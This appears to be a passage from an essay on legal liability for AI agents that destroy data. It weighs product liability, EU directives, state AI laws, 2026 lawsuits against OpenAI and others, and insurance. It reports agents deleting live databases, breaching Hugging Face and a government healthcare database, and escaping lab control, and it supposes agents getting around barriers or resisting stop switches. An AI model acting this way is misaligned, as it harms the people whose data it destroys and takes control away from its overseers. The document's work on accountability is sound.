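Product liability suits a duty to limit damage because it focuses on a product's design. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have "reduced or avoided" its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The customer could propose, as the alternative, the same agent with a cap on deletions. Shi and colleagues' experiments would support her, because their limits on tool calls left task completion about the same. A full sandbox would be harder to argue for, because it noticeably reduced the work agents completed in Davidovich and colleagues'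 tests.

She could also point to Railway, which responded to the PocketOS accident by adding a delay before deletions take effect. In federal court, an injured person generally cannot use a company's own later improvement to prove that its earlier design was defective, but a competitor's improvement can be evidence that a safer design was practical.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that most American courts do not require proof of an alternative design. They use some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs a product's benefits against its dangers. This makes the customer's case easier to prove, but a specific alternative is still her best evidence, because a general complaint that agents are risky gives a jury little idea of what the seller should have done.

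The seller may argue that an agent is not a product. Courts have traditionally limited "product" to physical objects and applied more lenient rules to services. Sharkey considers this distinction a poor fit for AI and would instead ask whether a technology exposes society to grave, widespread harm. Product liability developed to deal with cars and then with mass production. A federal court in Florida took a step in this direction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, when it let product claims proceed over the design of a chatbot app but not over the ideas it expressed. An agent's lack of a cap on deletions is clearly a design issue.

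Ramakrishnan prefers negligence as the main basis for liability, partly because product liability misses some important cases, such as a developer's internal use of its own model. OpenAI never sold the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a rule about products on the market might not apply to it, but negligence could.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that existing law needs only modest changes because AI largely resembles traditional products. One change would be to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a hairline crack in a bottle. American law holds sellers liable for such defects however careful they were. The customer would not need to propose a safer design. But she would have to show what was wrong with the data, which could be just as hard.

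This rule is mostly about prevention, but any rule that makes a seller pay for the whole loss also gives it a reason to limit damage. Suppose the seller has 1,000 customers like the shop, each with a 2% annual chance of a $10 million failure. It would expect to pay $200 million a year. Limiting each loss to $1 million would reduce this to $20 million, so the seller would have good reason to do so even without a court order. But Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability (liability without carelessness) on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

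### The new European rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. It covers software placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products, though an update that substantially changes an older agent can bring it under the 2024 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

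The customer has to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this defect caused her loss, but she does not have to prove carelessness. A court will presume a defect if the seller refuses to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer has shown that it is likely. The seller cannot exclude this liability by contract.

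The directive covers destroyed data, but only for individuals, and only if they do not use the data professionally.

| Loss | US negligence or product liability | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's family photographs | Uncertain, because of the economic loss rule | Covered |
| The designer's drawings | Uncertain, for the same reason | Excluded as professional data |
| The shop's own $10 million | Usually limited by its contract | Excluded, because the shop is a company |
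| A leaked home address | Varies by state and by the harm that follows | Excluded, though privacy law may apply |
| A patient injured after a hospital's agent deletes a record | Covered | Covered |

A victim who wins may not receive much money, since family photographs have little market value and national law decides whether to compensate distress. According to the directive's preamble, there may also be no material loss if the victim can recover the data for free, for example from a backup. A seller whose product reliably restores deleted files therefore reduces both the harm and its own liability.

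European privacy law places a more direct duty on the shop. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that handle personal data to take security measures suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore the data promptly after an incident. People can claim compensation, including for distress, if a violation harms them. This security duty is probably the clearest example in present law of a duty to make a failure less severe, and it applies whether a flood, a thief or an AI agent caused the failure. The United States has a narrower equivalent in its health privacy rules, which require hospitals to keep retrievable copies of electronic patient records.

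### What the AI statutes require

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, the same two factors as in *p* × *h*. It requires makers to design high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar that brings the system to a safe state. These systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to do this.

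These rules would not have helped the shop's customers, because an agent that fixes a shop's software is outside the high-risk category, which covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, along with AI in certain regulated products. The EU has also postponed the rules, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The Act also sets no maximum time for stopping a system. In July, OpenAI's responders were able to stop the agents' tests, but did not begin to do so until five and a half hours after the alert.

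The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more for ordinary agents. From 11 December 2027, makers of most software sold in the EU will have to design it to reduce the impact of security incidents. Under the Product Liability Directive, courts presume a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If courts apply this presumption to missing damage limits, the customer would have a much easier case. But an agent's mistake may not count as a security incident if no attacker was involved.

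American state laws focus on disasters and disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The shop's loss is a hundredth of that dollar threshold. Developers must report certain safety incidents within 15 days, but loss of control is its own category of reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone.

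SB 53 lets the state penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a promise to pause a test within 30 minutes of a serious alert would become enforceable if the developer included it there. The weakness is that developers choose their own limits and, like the people who chose the limits at Merrill Lynch, have reasons to set them loosely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could check whether a stop switch works, which would be better than reading a description of it. None of the three laws sets a maximum loss or requires a backup.

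The proposed federal AI LEAD Act would change more for the customer. As Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, the bill would remove three of the customer's main obstacles by classifying AI systems as products, letting people sue over financial injury, and restricting contract terms that waive their rights. Because its design test also depends on whether a reasonable alternative design existed, courts would still decide case by case which limits an agent should have.

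### The lawsuits of autumn 2026

None of the three main California lawsuits that followed the year's laboratory incidents seeks compensation for a victim. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed the first, against OpenAI, on 29 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law and wants a court order against further unauthorised access. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

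LASST relies on a California law, in effect since January, that bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes one defense, but the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim. LASST must also show that it was itself injured, and it points to dozens of hours its staff diverted to the incident. Its founder said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

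On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face, including access to an Australian government healthcare database and the false report to Philadelphia's police.

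California itself sued OpenAI four days later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state appears to have singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

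California's suit could lead an American court to order damage-limiting measures without first solving the problem of financial loss. The state argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which a court can order a company to remove. A judge could, for example, require sealed test environments and a working automatic shutdown. OpenAI can answer that it has already strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring, so the outcome may depend on whether the state can show that the danger continues.

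### Whether lawsuits bring information out

Scholars disagree about how the threat of lawsuits affects what companies know about their own failures. Sharkey argues that product liability brings out information. Drug companies, for example, keep studying medicines after approval partly because patients may sue, and what they learn helps regulators write better rules. Sharkey would use liability to bring out information about AI until regulators know enough to set standards, and eventually combine liability with those standards.

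Ramakrishnan fears that liability could discourage developers from investigating strange risks, because an injured person could use the findings as evidence against them. Liability alone would then be "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", since society depends on developers to discover these risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts must have the power to check developers' work before anyone is harmed.

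Evidence from 2026 gives some support to both views. When an agent deletes a live database, the victim knows at once and can demand the logs in court, much as an injured patient can demand a drug company's studies. But two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents entered noticed nothing until Anthropic searched its records and told them. A company afraid of lawsuits might not have searched. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. So liability probably works better for losses that customers can see than for failures inside laboratories, where a legal duty to search and report would be more useful.

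### Dividing the duty

Several companies could have reduced the shop's loss. Legal economists usually favour holding the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible, the party that can avoid or reduce the harm at the lowest cost. For an agent, that party differs from one safeguard to the next.

| Safeguard | Best placed to provide it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model version and a working way to abandon a task | Developer | Only the developer controls changes to the model |
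| A default cap on deletions | Seller of the finished agent | It can build the cap once for every customer |
| Narrow credentials and a delay before deletion | Tool provider, such as a database host | It receives every command, however the agent sends it |
| A separate backup, and no live data in tests | Deployer | It knows which data matter |

Sharkey gives two reasons why a developer may remain responsible after another company builds on its model. Courts can hold the maker of a defective component liable, and the US Supreme Court held in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) that manufacturers of ship equipment could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. *DeVries* is of limited use here because it concerned warnings under maritime law, and a warning does little against an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

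Dividing the duty too neatly could repeat the failure that Yao and colleagues found in agents' tools, where the programmers on each side expected the other to ask for confirmation. Customers also cannot be expected to know which company left out which safeguard. The EU directive partly solves this by letting a victim claim the full amount from any company liable under it. The liable companies can then divide the amount among themselves. But a rich developer may end up paying for a small seller's carelessness.

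The tool provider is in some ways the best party to bear a duty enforced in advance. The SEC's Market Access Rule puts the duty on the broker that controls access to the exchange, and a database host is in a similar position. But the host cannot tell whether a company wants its old records deleted. It could delay and cap deletions by default, and require the deployer to deliberately change these settings.

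### Whether insurers could enforce it

An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to demand limits on the damage. In the earlier example, a $1 million cap on the shop's losses would cut the insurer's expected payments by $180,000 a year, so it could afford a discount larger than the $100,000 the cap might cost. Cyber insurers already ask many applicants about their backups.

Compulsory insurance would matter most for companies that could not pay for the harm they cause. The seller in the earlier example has 1,000 customers and an expected bill of $200 million a year. If it has only $50 million, it can never pay more than that, so caps that reduce the bill to $20 million save it just $30 million. The caps would cost $100 million, at $100,000 per customer, so the seller would leave them out, although they prevent $180 million of harm. An insurer responsible for the whole bill would charge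 for that harm, which would give the seller a reason to install the caps.

However, many insurers are wary of AI. In January 2026, new standard policy wording from the company Verisk gave American insurers an easy way to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. One reason they are wary is that many customers may fail at once. If a bad model update caused failures at 300 of the 1,000 shops, the claims would reach $3 billion. Caps would reduce this to $300 million. The event would be just as large relative to a year's expected claims, but an insurer could survive it much more easily.

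Insurers also need to know what risk they are covering. PocketOS did not realise what its own token could do, so it could not have described the danger accurately when applying for insurance. An insurer could require a test in which a harmless program tries to delete dummy records using every credential it can find. But if the economic loss rule blocks most claims, liability insurers have little to pay and so little reason to require precautions. Liability insurance cannot do much for the shop's customers until the rules about who can sue change.

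Some disasters are too large for any insurer. Weil argues in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for strict liability and for punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss. Suppose that for every 1,000 failures like the shop's, one disaster costs $100 billion and bankrupts whoever caused it. Adding $100 million to the damages in each smaller case would make sellers pay for that risk in advance, and a seller could argue for a smaller addition if its limits on the agent would also help against the disaster. But a jury would have to guess how common such disasters are. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, the ratio this example requires.

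### What a workable duty would have to specify

A law would first have to define which agents it covers. The definition could include any agent that can change or delete other people's data, send messages or move money without a person approving each action. It would then apply to both a bank and a two-person business that uses an agent to answer email. The burden would be heaviest for small deployers, so sellers and tool providers should do most of the work, because they can build a safeguard once and switch it on for everyone.

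It would also have to allow damages for lost data and the direct costs of losing it, or the shop's customers would gain little. The economic loss rule has a good reason behind it, since without it a failure at one large cloud company could expose that company to claims from millions of people. The law could allow claims only from those whose own data the agent destroyed or leaked, and not from businesses that only lost trade as a result. Some serious losses would still go uncompensated.

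Setting the limits is the hardest part. A general duty of reasonable care gives engineers little guidance, but a fixed maximum, such as 5,000 records, would be too strict for one company and too loose for another. It would also go out of date as agents change. A better rule might require each deployer, before it starts using an agent, to set a maximum loss and a maximum time for stopping the agent, and to justify both based on its ordinary work. Deployers would be tempted to set high limits, as Merrill Lynch did, so a regulator or insurer would need the power to reject them.

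Companies would then have to show that the limits work, through something like the crash test proposed for agents, and repeat the test whenever the model or its permissions change. Frequent testing would be expensive, and a certificate could give deployers false confidence, because a capable model may still find a way around barriers that passed. Testing could still reveal inadequate limits, since a stop switch that fails a simple test will certainly not stop an agent that is trying to keep running.

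The law would need to require logs that the agent cannot alter, so that a court can work out what was lost and when. Detailed logs can contain customers' private information and become a target for thieves. Injured people can also use the logs as evidence against the company, which may discourage companies from recording more than the minimum. A legal presumption against any company whose required logs are missing would reduce the temptation to record so little.

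Finally, the law would have to say what a company gains by complying. A company may see little point in meeting every limit if it can still owe the full loss, but if compliance protects it completely, it has less reason to improve a badly behaved model. American car law offers a reasonable compromise, in which meeting a federal standard counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not end the case. Agent makers would rightly object that this leaves them uncertain about what they owe, but complete protection would leave customers without a remedy whenever the standard proved too weak.
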